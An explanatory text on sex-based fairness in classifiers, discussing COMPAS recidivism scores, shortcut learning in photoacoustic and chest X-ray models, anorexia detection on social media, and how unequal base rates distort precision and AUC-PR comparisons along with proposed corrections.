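COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, closely resembles the table's classifier that does not infer sex. Its general recidivism scale, which runs from 1 to 10, does not distinguish between men and women. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica mainly studied race, but the data also allow a comparison by sex.

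Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, made this comparison for 7,214 defendants, 81% of them men. He counted defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or more, and recorded an event if prosecutors charged them with another crime within two years.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 5,819 | 1,395 |
| Base rate | 47.3% | 35.7% |
| Sensitivity | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| False positive rate | 32.4% | 32.1% |
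| Precision | 63.5% | 51.3% |

The error rates are almost the same for both sexes, but a flag is much less likely to be correct for women. The difference in base rates accounts for nearly all of this gap. If women had the men's sensitivity and false positive rate but kept their own base rate, their precision would be 51.9%, within a percentage point of the actual figure. COMPAS also ranks people by risk about equally well within each sex. Downey, in *Fairness by Gender*, reports an AUROC of 0.71 for men and 0.69 for women.

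At every score, not only at the threshold of 5, women were less likely than men to face a new charge. Downey estimates that women received scores one to two points higher than men with the same actual risk. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports that errors for women were mostly at high scores and errors for men mostly at low scores, so COMPAS treated women too harshly and men too leniently. A judge who read a 7 as the same risk for everyone would tend to detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men the judge released.

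Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had built its two-year file incorrectly. Among people with less than two years of data after their COMPAS screening, it kept those who had reoffended and dropped those who had not. The file therefore contains 998 too many reoffenders, and its two-year reoffending rate is 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The mistake inflates precision but hardly changes sensitivity or the false positive rate. If it inflated the odds of reoffending by the same factor for both sexes, the correct precision would be about 55% for men and 42% for women, and the gap would be as large as before.

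The other qualification is that the records show charges, not crimes. Many people who commit a crime are never charged, and the likelihood of a charge depends on where police patrol and whom prosecutors pursue. If police and prosecutors were more lenient towards women for the same conduct, women's true risk would be higher than it appears, and COMPAS would overstate it by less. We cannot tell from the data how much of the 12-point difference in base rates comes from such leniency.

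The obvious response is to include sex in the score. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime later, and Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for this reason. Research Outreach describes a study by Hamilton of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, which also found that COMPAS overpredicted women's risk. It reports that the county kept using the general scale even though a version for women was available. Including sex would make a given score mean the same thing for women and men, but it would also make the error rates unequal, because an imperfect classifier cannot equalise both precision and error rates when base rates differ.

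### How a classifier picks up sex without being told

Leaving sex out of the input, as the COMPAS general scale does, often fails to keep it from affecting the scores. A neural network that reads images or text can learn to recognise sex from the same input it uses to detect the event. Breast outline and ribcage shape indicate sex in a chest X-ray, as do pronouns, names and topics in text. The network can learn to use these cues without being designed to, because any feature correlated with the label lowers the penalty during training. If 10% of men and 4% of women have the event, a feature that separates men from women helps predict it.

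Cho describes an experiment in which Rickman took 617 real long-term-care records, changed only the pronouns and other gendered terms, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively when the person was presented as a man, but softened the same facts into emotional sensitivity and anxiety when the person was presented as a woman. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. The experiment tested summarising rather than classification, but it shows that some models respond to sex cues in text even when the medical facts are identical.

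Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease itself. Doctors routinely and rightly consider sex in a diagnosis, but a classifier's reliance on it becomes a problem when sex and disease are related differently in the training data than where the classifier is used. For example, a hospital might have collected images of sick patients from a mostly male ward and images of healthy people from mostly female volunteers.

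Suppose a clinic uses the hypothetical classifier that infers sex, but 10% of its female patients have the event instead of 4%. The classifier still uses the 4% base rate, so a woman with a true risk of 30% receives a score of 14%. It misses 170 of 300 women with the event, compared with 112 if it used the correct base rate. AUROC among women would not reveal the error, because subtracting the same constant from every woman's log-odds leaves it at 0.92.

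### An experiment that varied the base rates

*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models for photoacoustic tomography* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) is the best-controlled test of this mechanism for sex. It used calf muscle images from 147 people to diagnose peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs. The images came from photoacoustic tomography, which sends light into the body and records the sound waves the tissue emits in response.

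A neural network could tell men from women in these images with an AUROC of 0.75, nearly as high as the 0.79 that a similar network reached for the disease. The sex classifier also worked on a separate group of 30 healthy volunteers, with an AUROC of 0.81 for images of the calf, 0.70 for the forearm and 0.68 for the neck, although its training data included no forearm or neck images. The cues probably include differences in the thickness of skin and fat, which affect how light travels through the tissue.

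Knopp and colleagues then trained disease classifiers on sets of 48 people. Each set had 24 men and 24 women, and 24 of the 48 people were patients. They varied only how the patients were divided between the sexes, and described each set by the ratio of men's base rate to women's.

| Ratio of base rates | Men with the disease | Women with the disease | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 1 |
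| 2 | 16 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 25 |
| Infinite | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | Infinite |

The last column, which determines how far apart the scores of men and women should be for the same evidence, shows that these imbalances were severe. Even the set with a ratio of 2 gives a larger shift than the invented dataset, where the base rates differ by a factor of 2.5 and the odds by only 2.7. In the most extreme set, every man was ill and every woman healthy, so a network could have fitted the training data perfectly by recognising sex and ignoring the arteries.

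For each ratio, the team trained an ensemble of ten networks and tested it on sets with all four ratios. The networks trained on equal base rates did about equally well on every test set. Those trained on the most extreme set did well on a test set with the same imbalance, but their AUROC was 0.21 lower on a balanced one. A classifier can use sex as a shortcut on the extreme test set, where a program that recognised only sex would have an AUROC of 1, compared with 0.5 on a balanced set. A developer who splits one skewed dataset at random into training and test sets would therefore overestimate how well the classifier detects the disease.

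The networks also missed disease more often in women as the imbalance grew. Knopp and colleagues calculated the ratio of missed patients to false alarms for each sex, then took the difference between women and men. The median difference over ten runs rose with each step in the base-rate ratio. The mean difference fell slightly between the base-rate ratio of 5 and the extreme set, which the team attributes to the small test pool of 40 people.

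Two further analyses examined how the networks represent sex. In the first, the team froze a network trained to recognise sex and retrained only its last layer to detect the disease. It reached an AUROC of 0.70, which suggests that some of the same features serve both tasks, although the confidence interval, from 0.48 to 0.90, includes chance. In the second, the distance between the internal representations of men and women was about three times as large in the network trained on the extreme set (6.2) as in the one trained on equal base rates (2.1), while the distance between sick and healthy people hardly changed. The second analysis is the more direct evidence that the imbalance made the networks more sensitive to sex.

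The design cannot fully separate the effect of the shortcut from the effect of having too few examples. As the base-rate ratio rose, the number of women with the disease in the training set fell from 12 to 8, 4 and 0, so the networks also had fewer examples from which to learn what the disease looks like in women. A test that kept the number of sick women constant and added healthy ones would vary the base rate alone. The small numbers also make the size of the effects uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for the balanced disease classifier's AUROC runs from 0.60 to 0.94. However, the effects are in the direction that the log-odds formula predicts, and the results complement the 2020 chest X-ray experiment, in which Larrazabal and colleagues kept base rates equal and varied only group size.

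### Missed anorexia cases in social media posts

When an event is more common in one sex, a classifier that can infer sex should miss a smaller share of events in that sex than in the other. One well-known study found the reverse.

Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa on Social Media*, trained classifiers to recognise signs of anorexia in a year of Spanish-language Twitter posts. Psychologists and psychiatrists had read the posts and labelled 177 users as showing signs of anorexia, and 326 others served as controls. The classifiers used measures of each user's vocabulary, emotions and activity, such as how often they wrote in the first person singular. They missed 8.2% of cases among women and 0.5% among men.

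The dataset had 284 women, of whom 127 (45%) had anorexia, and 219 men, of whom 50 (23%) did. The odds of anorexia were therefore 2.7 times as high for women as for men. The invented dataset has the same ratio by coincidence, but there the odds were higher for men. A classifier that relied on base rates would have given women higher scores than men for the same posts, and would have missed fewer of the women's cases. Base rates therefore do not explain the gap. Neither does the number of examples, because women supplied more records and more than twice as many events.

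The errors also do not fit a shift in scores. Moving one group's scores up or down relative to the threshold trades missed cases for false alarms, but women seem to have had more of both. In a later part of the study, a logistic regression missed 13.6% of the women's cases and 1.2% of the men's. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of non-events correctly left unflagged, was 79% for women and 95% for men, which implies false positive rates of about 28% and 9%. The exact rates are uncertain because they do not fit well with the published F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity. But with a balanced accuracy 16 points lower for women, the classifier must have been worse at separating women with anorexia from women without it.

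Solans Noguero and colleagues suggest that this is because healthy women talk more about diets and their bodies than healthy men do. A man who writes about calories stands out from other men, but a woman who does so may not stand out from other women. In terms of the formula, the gap would come from the evidence and not from the base rate. Several details are consistent with this explanation:

- Classifiers trained on women alone, which would learn the women's base rate exactly, did no better. The gap widened when the researchers trained a separate model for each gender.
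- The human experts had similar difficulties. Four of the five agreed with the final label more often for men, and pairs of experts also agreed with each other slightly more about men.
- Some of the controls were users whose posts contained anorexia-related keywords but who did not have the disorder. If more of these users were women, the healthy women in the dataset would have been harder to distinguish from the ill ones.

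The explanation remains a hypothesis, since the researchers did not test it directly, for example by removing the diet-related measures and retraining.

The size of the gap between 8.2% and 0.5% is also uncertain. Only 50 men in the data had anorexia, so 0.5% is a quarter of one man and must be an average over several classifiers or test sets. One more missed man would add two percentage points. The researchers also relied on a neural network to guess users' gender from names, profile descriptions and pictures, and it was about 84% accurate in a manual check. Wrong guesses would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so the real gap could be larger.

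Cho cites this study as evidence that detection failed for both sexes, and attributes the failure for men to stigma, which leaves too few cases to learn from. But the study's original result for men was the opposite. The classifiers detected men's cases better than women's, even though only 50 cases came from men.

### One threshold for 117 chest X-ray models

The photoacoustic and anorexia studies each concern one task and a few hundred people at most. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, looked for gaps on a much larger scale. Earlier research they summarise had found that chest X-ray models were more likely to label a sick patient healthy if the patient was female. Such a gap can arise because the model ranks women's images less accurately, which lowers their AUROC, or because women's scores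 are lower overall, which leaves AUROC unchanged but means fewer women are flagged at a shared threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues tested which of these was more common.

They built 117 models, one for each combination of nine image encoders and 13 findings. An encoder is a network already trained to turn an image into a list of numbers, and a finding is an abnormality or object on the X-ray, such as a fracture, fluid around the lungs or a pacemaker. For each model, they kept the encoder fixed and trained a logistic regression on its output, using images pooled from several hospitals. They then chose one threshold per model, the score that caught 80% of the events in a validation set, and applied it to everyone. The logistic regression gave extra weight to events because they are rare. This adds the same constant to the log-odds of men and women, so it does not remove a difference between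 them.

The team compared men and women in five datasets, which they treated as five hospitals. They measured the gap in AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate as the larger value minus the smaller, so the gap could never be negative. Measured this way, a gap is almost always above zero even when a model works equally well for both sexes, because each value comes from a limited number of patients. To find out how large a gap chance alone would produce, they proceeded as follows:

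1. They drew patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until they had a new test set with the same number of patients. Each patient came with all of their images.
2. They calculated the measure for men and for women in the new set, and subtracted each sex's value in the original test set. This removed any real difference between the sexes and left only the random variation.
3. They recorded the gap between the two remainders, and repeated the process 1,000 times.
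4. They compared the observed gap with these 1,000 gaps. The p-value was, in essence, the share of them that were at least as large.

Because they ran many tests, they corrected the p-values to limit the share of false discoveries and counted a gap as significant if the corrected value was below 0.05.

It matters a lot whether a test samples patients or images, because several X-rays of one patient resemble one another and so carry less information than the same number from different people. To demonstrate this, the team randomly shuffled the patients' recorded race, so that any gap between race groups was due to chance. A test that treated each image as independent still found a gap in false positive rates (uncorrected p < 0.05) in 52% of cases. The test that sampled patients found one in 5% of cases, the rate expected by chance.

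The table gives the number of models with a significant gap between men and women. Not every dataset has labels for all 13 findings, so the number of models varies.

| Dataset | Models tested | Significant gap in AUROC | Significant gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| PadChest | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

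In four of the five datasets, no model had a significant gap in AUROC. All eight significant gaps were in PadChest, a Spanish collection. Seven of them were for an enlarged heart, where AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. Gaps in the false positive rate were common in every dataset except the NIH data.

The errors mostly followed the pattern a shift in scores would produce. One sex had both the lower false positive rate and the lower sensitivity in 102 of MIMIC-CXR's 117 models and 87 of CheXpert's. If the two rates were unrelated, this would happen in about 59 models per dataset. A lower false positive rate for one sex therefore usually did not mean that the model worked better for that sex, because it also missed a larger share of that sex's findings. In the anorexia study, however, women had both the higher false positive rate and the lower sensitivity.

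Pooling patients from several hospitals can also create a gap that no single hospital has. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the patients from all the datasets, 28 of the 117 models had a significant sex gap in AUROC. When they calculated the gap within each hospital and averaged the results, none did. The gaps in false positive rate remained significant in 101 to 107 models, depending on whether the team also compared only patients of similar age or only X-rays taken from the same angle. Differences in age or X-ray angle therefore cannot account for most of these gaps.

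It is unclear whether differences in base rates cause the shift in women's scores. The study did not vary base rates, and Lotfinia and colleagues point out that a significant gap does not show what caused it. Women's scores could also be higher or lower because their anatomy changes the image, or because the disease is at a different stage when they have the X-ray. Across race groups, a gap in false positive rates appeared even when the encoder was an untrained network with random weights. That gap was almost as large as with the trained encoders, and training encoders on equal numbers of images from each race group did not remove it. If the same holds for sex, the shift arises mainly when the logistic regression learns from the labelled images, which is also when differences in base rates would have an effect.

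Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds, but they conclude that developers who find a gap should examine each group's threshold before retraining a model. This advice fits a gap where error rates differ but AUROC is equal. It would not help with a gap like the one in the anorexia data, where the classifier separated women's cases less well at any threshold.

Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for equal AUROC is limited, because a gap that is not significant may still exist. With the hospitals kept separate, a sex gap in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.035 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests, so the study could easily have missed smaller gaps. When the team applied a simpler version of their test to nine published studies, only one of 34 differences in AUROC was significant, a difference of 0.014 between men and women in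 MIMIC-CXR. That difference was not significant under a more cautious formula.

The same caution applies to the NIH dataset, where no gap of either kind was significant. Its test set has 25,596 images from only 2,797 patients, about nine per patient, compared with four in MIMIC-CXR. Chance produces larger gaps in such a set, so the lack of significant differences in false positive rates may reflect the small number of patients as much as real equality between men and women.

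The study also tested only one kind of classifier, a logistic regression on a fixed encoder, trained on many images of both sexes. Networks trained in full on data with few or no women can still rank women's images less accurately, as Larrazabal and colleagues found.

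## Comparing AUC-PR between men and women

Lotfinia and colleagues compared men and women with AUROC, but many studies of rare events report AUC-PR instead. The chance level of AUC-PR is the base rate, so a classifier that separates events from non-events equally well in both sexes will have a higher AUC-PR for the sex in which the event is more common. Some proposed corrections remove this effect, but others only change its size or direction.

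### From a ranked list to average precision

To draw the precision-recall curve for one group, an analyst sorts the group's records by score, from highest to lowest, and moves the decision threshold down the list. At each step, the analyst plots the sensitivity and precision that would result from flagging every record so far.

Average precision, the usual estimate of the area under the curve, is the mean of the precisions at each place in the ranked list where an event appears. If a list of eight people has events in first, third and sixth place, the precision at those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the average precision is 0.72. An analyst can get the same result by multiplying each increase in sensitivity (here, a third per event) by the precision at that point and adding the products.

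The base rate comes in through precision. In a group with base rate b, a threshold with sensitivity S and false positive rate F flags a share bS of the group correctly and a share (1 − b)F wrongly, so

precision = bS / (bS + (1 − b)F)

A random classifier that flags 30% of people flags 30% of the events and 30% of the non-events. S and F are then equal and cancel, leaving a precision of b. This holds at every threshold, so the curve is a horizontal line at b and the average precision is also b.

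Nugroho (2020), in *An Aggregate Method for Thorax Diseases Classification*, gives the chance level of AUC-PR as 0.50 when events and non-events are equally common, and 0.09 when there are ten non-events for every event. An AUC-PR of 0.50 is therefore good for a rare disease but may be poor for a common one.

### One ROC curve, two average precisions

Suppose a classifier has the same ROC curve for men and women in the invented dataset, and the curve passes through three points. The middle point corresponds to the threshold used in the first section.

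| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision for men (b = 0.10) | Precision for women (b = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.816 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.571 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.077 |

Sensitivity rises by 0.2 at the first threshold and by 0.4 at each of the others, so the average precisions are:

- Men: 0.2 × 0.816 + 0.4 × 0.571 + 0.4 × 0.182 = 0.46
- Women: 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.333 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.29

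The classifier's AUROC is 0.88 for both men and women, and at any threshold it detects the same share of events and falsely flags the same share of non-events in both groups. The gap in average precision therefore comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

A real test set has a separate threshold for almost every record, so the calculation has hundreds of steps instead of three. With few points, the result depends on how the analyst interpolates between them. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, note that straight lines are correct between points on a ROC curve but not on a precision-recall curve. For example, halfway between the last two thresholds, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.275, so precision for men is 0.24. A straight line on the precision-recall plot would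 give 0.38.

### Scores relative to chance

Because the chance level is 0.10 for men and 0.04 for women, analysts may restate each average precision (AP) relative to chance. They can subtract the chance level b, divide by it, or rescale the score to (AP − b)/(1 − b), so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. The table applies all three methods to the same ROC curve and adds a hypothetical third group in which half the people have the event.

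| | Women (b = 0.04) | Men (b = 0.10) | Third group (b = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Minus chance | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Rescaled | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Divided by chance | 7.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

None of these scores removes the effect of the base rate. Subtracting the base rate or rescaling leaves men ahead, and dividing by it puts women ahead, although the classifier separates events from non-events equally well in every column. A developer could therefore claim that the classifier works better for women by reporting only the ratio, or better for men by reporting only the difference.

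This pattern follows from the formula for precision. Precision divided by the base rate b is S / (F + b(S − F)). For a classifier that is better than chance, S is greater than F, so this ratio falls as the base rate rises. Rescaled precision is b(S − F) / (F + b(S − F)), which rises with the base rate. Precision minus chance is the rescaled score multiplied by 1 − b, so it first rises and then falls as the base rate increases. At the middle threshold, it is largest when the base rate is about 22%. The third group therefore scores lower than men after chance is subtracted, even though its average precision is much higher.

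These scores are still useful for questions about one group in its own population:

- The difference measures how many more events a set of flags contains than a random selection of the same size. On average across the levels of sensitivity, 100 flagged men include 36 more events than 100 men chosen at random.
- The ratio measures how many times more efficient flagging is than random selection. A screening programme might use it to decide whether a classifier is worth running at all. Its upper limit is 1/b, which is 10 for men and 25 for women, so a ratio of 7.2 for women is further from the maximum than 4.6 for men.
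- The rescaled score measures how far the classifier has moved from random selection towards perfect precision. It has the same end points in every group, which makes it look comparable across groups, but the points in between still depend on the base rate.

Testing whether a classifier has learned to recognise the event equally well in men and women requires a different correction.

### The part of the plot that no classifier can reach

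Boyd and colleagues proposed a correction based on the worst possible result instead of the chance level. Unlike sensitivity and false positive rate, sensitivity and precision cannot occur in every combination. In their example with 100 events and 200 non-events, a sensitivity of 0.6 with a precision of 0.2 would require 60 correct flags and 240 false alarms, more than the number of non-events.

The lowest possible precision at a given sensitivity is the one that results from flagging every non-event. Setting F to 1 in the precision formula gives bS / (bS + 1 − b). The area under this lowest curve is the minimum AUC-PR, which even a classifier that ranks every non-event above every event would receive:

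minimum AUC-PR = 1 + (1 − b) ln(1 − b) / b

In the invented dataset, the minimum AUC-PR is 0.05 for men and 0.02 for women. The minimum is much larger when events are common. In the anorexia study by Solans Noguero and colleagues, 45% of the women and 23% of the men had the disorder, so the minimum would be 0.27 for women and 0.12 for men. Boyd and colleagues point out that discarding non-events to raise the base rate from 1% to 50% adds about 0.3 to the minimum without changing the classifier.

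The minimum also matters more when analysts consider only high sensitivities, as researchers sometimes do for screening tasks where missing a case has serious consequences. For men in the invented dataset, the minimum is 9% of the highest possible area for sensitivities from 0.8 to 1, compared with 5% over the whole curve.

Boyd and colleagues rescale the AUC-PR by subtracting its minimum possible value and dividing by the distance between that minimum and 1, so the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1 in every dataset. They decided against rescaling by the chance level because a classifier that does worse than chance would have a negative score and the lowest possible score would depend on the base rate.

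Boyd and colleagues' normalised score changes the comparison between men and women only slightly. It is 0.44 for men and 0.27 for women, which narrows the gap from 0.175 to 0.161. When events are rare, the minimum AUC-PR is so close to zero that subtracting it changes little, and the base rate mostly affects the part of the score above the minimum. Boyd and colleagues say that normalising reduces the base rate's effect but does not eliminate it. Their main concern was averaging results over several datasets, where one dataset with common events can dominate the average.

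### Precision gain and recall gain

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, changed the scale of both axes. They compare a classifier with the simple policy of flagging everyone, which has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of b. They argue that a threshold with precision or sensitivity below b is worse than this policy, so only values between b and 1 are of interest. They also argue that precision belongs on a harmonic scale, in which the analyst averages reciprocals. Ordinary averages of precision, including the one in average precision, therefore have no clear meaning in their view. On their scale the two quantities become:

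precision gain = (precision − b) / ((1 − b) × precision)

recall gain = (sensitivity − b) / ((1 − b) × sensitivity)

Precision gain is the rescaled score from the previous table, calculated at one threshold and divided by precision. This division removes the base rate b, so precision gain simplifies to 1 − F/S. At the three thresholds it is 0.975, 0.917 and 0.5 for both men and women.

Sensitivity does not depend on the base rate, but recall gain does, because the change of scale introduces it. A sensitivity of 0.2 becomes a recall gain of 0.56 for men and 0.83 for women. The women's points move to the right, so the part of the curve with high precision gain takes up more of the plot. With straight lines between the points, which are correct on this scale, the area is 0.94 for men and 0.96 for women, so women now have a small advantage even though the ROC curves are identical.

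This is not a flaw for Flach and Kull's purpose, which was to help a developer choose between models on one dataset, where the base rate is the same for every model. They also show how their area relates to the expected F1 score. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* is a note on how precision, precision gain and recall gain change with the ratio of events to non-events, a relationship its abstract describes as apparently not well known.

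### Giving both sexes the same base rate

The most direct solution is to calculate precision for both sexes as if they had the same base rate. The analyst chooses a reference rate r and uses it in the formula in place of each group's own:

corrected precision = rS / (rS + (1 − r)F)

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed a correction of this type for the F1 score and AUC-PR, and named fairness evaluation as one use for it. They call the corrected metrics "calibrated", which here does not mean that scores agree with observed frequencies. In the invented example, the correction removes the gap, as it should when the ROC curves are identical. The corrected average precision is 0.46 for both sexes if r is 10%, and 0.29 for both if r is 4%.

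An analyst can make the same correction by weighting the false alarm counts. Women have 24 non-events for every event and men have nine, so the analyst multiplies the number of false alarms among women by 9/24, or 0.375. At the middle threshold, this reduces the count from 144 to 54. With 72 correct flags, precision for women rises from 33% to 57%, the same as for men.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies this idea to the F1 score. At the middle threshold, F1 is 0.59 for men and 0.43 for women. With a reference rate of 10%, F1 is 0.59 for both.

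The analyst could also change the test set by keeping all 120 women with the event and randomly drawing 1,080 of the 2,880 without it, which raises women's base rate to 10%. This discards 1,800 records, and the result depends on which ones remain. Repeating the draw and averaging the results reduces this problem. Giving each woman without the event a weight of 0.375 instead avoids it, because the calculation then uses every record. Lowering the men's base rate to 4% would be worse, since it would discard about 440 of the 700 men with the event, and events are the scarce part of the data.

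The analyst still has two decisions to make. The first is the reference rate, which affects the comparison whenever the ROC curves differ. Suppose the women's curve passed through false positive rates of 0.001, 0.06 and 0.7 at the same three sensitivities. The classifier would then be better for women among the highest scores and worse for them further down. At a reference rate of 4%, the average precision would be 0.32 for women and 0.29 for men. At 50%, it would be 0.80 for women and 0.83 for men. A low base rate gives more weight to the top of the ranking, because even a small false positive rate then produces many false alarms. It is therefore sensible to choose a rate close to the one where people will use the classifier, and to report whether the conclusion changes at other plausible rates.

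The other decision is whether to correct for the base rate at all. The correction assumes that sensitivity and the false positive rate would stay the same if the base rate changed. That is plausible if a hospital sees more women with the disease, but less so if those women also have a milder form of it. The corrected figure also describes a hypothetical population, so a doctor cannot use it to judge how far to trust a flag for a female patient.

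Like AUROC, corrected AUC-PR depends only on the order of scores within each sex, so it would not reveal that women's scores were too low for a shared threshold.

### Gender gaps in an image model

In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) show how much the base rate can affect a published gender gap. They tested CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text. For each type of object, such as an umbrella or a necktie, they treated images with the object as events and compared average precision between images of men and images of women.

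The images came from two public collections, Visual Genome (108,000 images) and MS-COCO (123,000). Neither collection records people's gender, so Hall and colleagues inferred it from words in the captions and object labels, such as "boy" or "bride", and left out images with words for both genders. They first followed earlier studies by using all the remaining images and leaving out rare objects, which gave 364 types of object in Visual Genome and 72 in MS-COCO.

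An object's base rate is the share of a group's images that contain it. If dresses appear in 10% of the images of women and 1% of the images of men, a random classifier has an average precision ten times as high for women. Hall and colleagues therefore drew new samples in which both groups had five images without the object for every image with it, a base rate of about 17%. They used the same ratio for every object and repeated the sampling 250 times.

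After the correction, CLIP's apparent advantage on images of women shrank or disappeared for umbrellas, dresses and hair, and the gap changed direction for earrings and helmets. Average precision over all objects had shown no significant difference between the groups, but after all the changes to the method, it was significantly higher for men in both collections. The unequal base rates had probably hidden this gap by raising women's average relative to men's.

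Sensitivity and the false positive rate changed much less when the base rates changed, as the formula predicts, but they depended more on which images counted as showing a man or a woman. Hall and colleagues had set a separate threshold for each type of object by maximising F1 on a fifth of the images. When they excluded images in which the person was very small, the thresholds changed, and some gaps in the error rates grew or were no longer significant. Average precision was less affected because it does not need a threshold.

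The corrected gaps are more reliable, but they still reflect more than how well the model recognises objects. Even when both groups have the same share of images with neckties, the other images can differ, and the false positive rate depends on what they contain. For example, suits and ties may appear together more often in images of men. The labels also differed between the groups. "Base" often meant a baseball base in images of men, but more often meant the bottom of an object in images of women. Annotators mislabelled hair ties as neckties much more often in images of women, so a model that correctly found no necktie in those images would lose precision or sensitivity for women.

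Hall and colleagues recommend that researchers either compare sensitivity and false positive rates or give every group the same ratio of events to non-events before using precision. They found similar effects when they compared continents instead of genders, using household photographs from around the world and two other image models. Fixing the ratio shrank many gaps between continents and, for some objects, changed which model had the larger gap.

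### An intensive-care alarm that works better for women

Correcting for the base rate can also widen a gap. In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) audited a program that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is likely to develop circulatory failure within 12 hours. The data came from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland, and 65% of the patients were men. The researchers defined circulatory failure as high blood lactate together with low blood pressure. The program updates its score every five minutes and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

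Each patient has many scores, and an analyst can treat each five-minute interval as a separate case. But a doctor needs only one alarm to act on, so Hoche and colleagues also used an event-based sensitivity, the share of circulatory failures that had at least one alarm in the preceding 12 hours. Their event-based AUC-PR is the area under the curve of alarm precision against this sensitivity.

The table gives the results of the example audit in *FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced their auditing software. Their correction follows the same principle as Siblini and colleagues' correction. It takes the group with the higher base rate as the reference and scales down the false alarms in the other group. In the test set, 780 of 3,253 men (24%) and 393 of 1,833 women (21%) had a circulatory failure, so the correction leaves the men's figures unchanged and improves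 the women's.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.908 | 0.921 |
| Event-based sensitivity | 0.793 | 0.816 |
| AUC-PR by five-minute interval | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| The same, corrected | 0.385 | 0.427 |
| Event-based AUC-PR | 0.674 | 0.715 |
| The same, corrected | 0.674 | 0.741 |

The alarm worked slightly better for women on all of these measures, although women supplied only about a third of the data. Uncorrected AUC-PR understated this advantage because the event was a little rarer among women, which lowered the alarm's precision for them. The correction widened the difference from 0.041 to 0.067 for the event-based score, and from 0.011 to 0.042 for the interval-based one.

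The correction raised women's precision at the chosen threshold from 0.558 to 0.596, a large change for such a small difference in base rates. The increase implies a weight of about 0.86 on each false positive among women. In the invented dataset the weight is 0.375, so an uncorrected comparison there would be much more misleading.

The gap in event-based sensitivity is easier to interpret. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women with a circulatory failure, the alarm would miss 23 more men than women. Hoche and colleagues describe the difference as statistically significant but small, and possibly acceptable on ethical grounds. Their significance test treats 100 random resamplings of the same patients as independent observations, so it is weak evidence that the gap is more than chance. They do not explain why the alarm works better for women, who were not at a disadvantage overall despite having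 fewer records.

In the *FAMEWS* paper, Hoche and colleagues question whether analysts should always correct for base rates, and suggest discussing with clinicians how a patient characteristic affects the frequency of the event. In their results, the correction reversed the gap between neurological patients and other patients. Only 6% of neurological patients had a circulatory failure, compared with 35% of cardiovascular patients. Before the correction, the interval-based AUC-PR for neurological patients was 0.172, 0.233 lower than for other patients. After the correction, it was 0.117 higher than for other patients.

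The alarm warned staff of only 48% of circulatory failures in neurological patients, compared with about 80% among men and women overall, even though the corrected score alone would suggest that it served neurological patients especially well. Staff often keep these patients' blood pressure high with medication, so the standard definition of circulatory failure probably does not suit them. Raising the blood-pressure limit in the definition by 10 mmHg for this group increased event-based sensitivity to 63%. Recalibrating the scores for each group and training separate models had not helped.

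## Choosing a model by its overall AUC-PR

Developers also use AUC-PR to choose among versions of a classifier trained with different settings. They score each version on a validation set (records held back from training) and keep the one with the highest score. If one version ranks men more accurately and another ranks women more accurately, the choice of measure can determine which sex gets the better classifier. AUC-PR is a common choice when events are rare. For example, *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selected its classifier by the highest validation AUC-PR because many abnormalities are rare.

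McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that choosing a model by its overall AUC-PR can widen the gap between groups with different base rates.

### How the two measures weight mistakes

McDermott and colleagues rewrite both measures as averages over events:

AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUC-PR = 1 − (1 − b) × average of (F / Q)

For each event, F is the share of non-events that score higher, Q is the share of all records that score higher, and b is the base rate of the whole dataset. Then (1 − b) × F / Q is the share of non-events among the records that score higher, which is 1 minus precision, so the second formula is another way of writing average precision.

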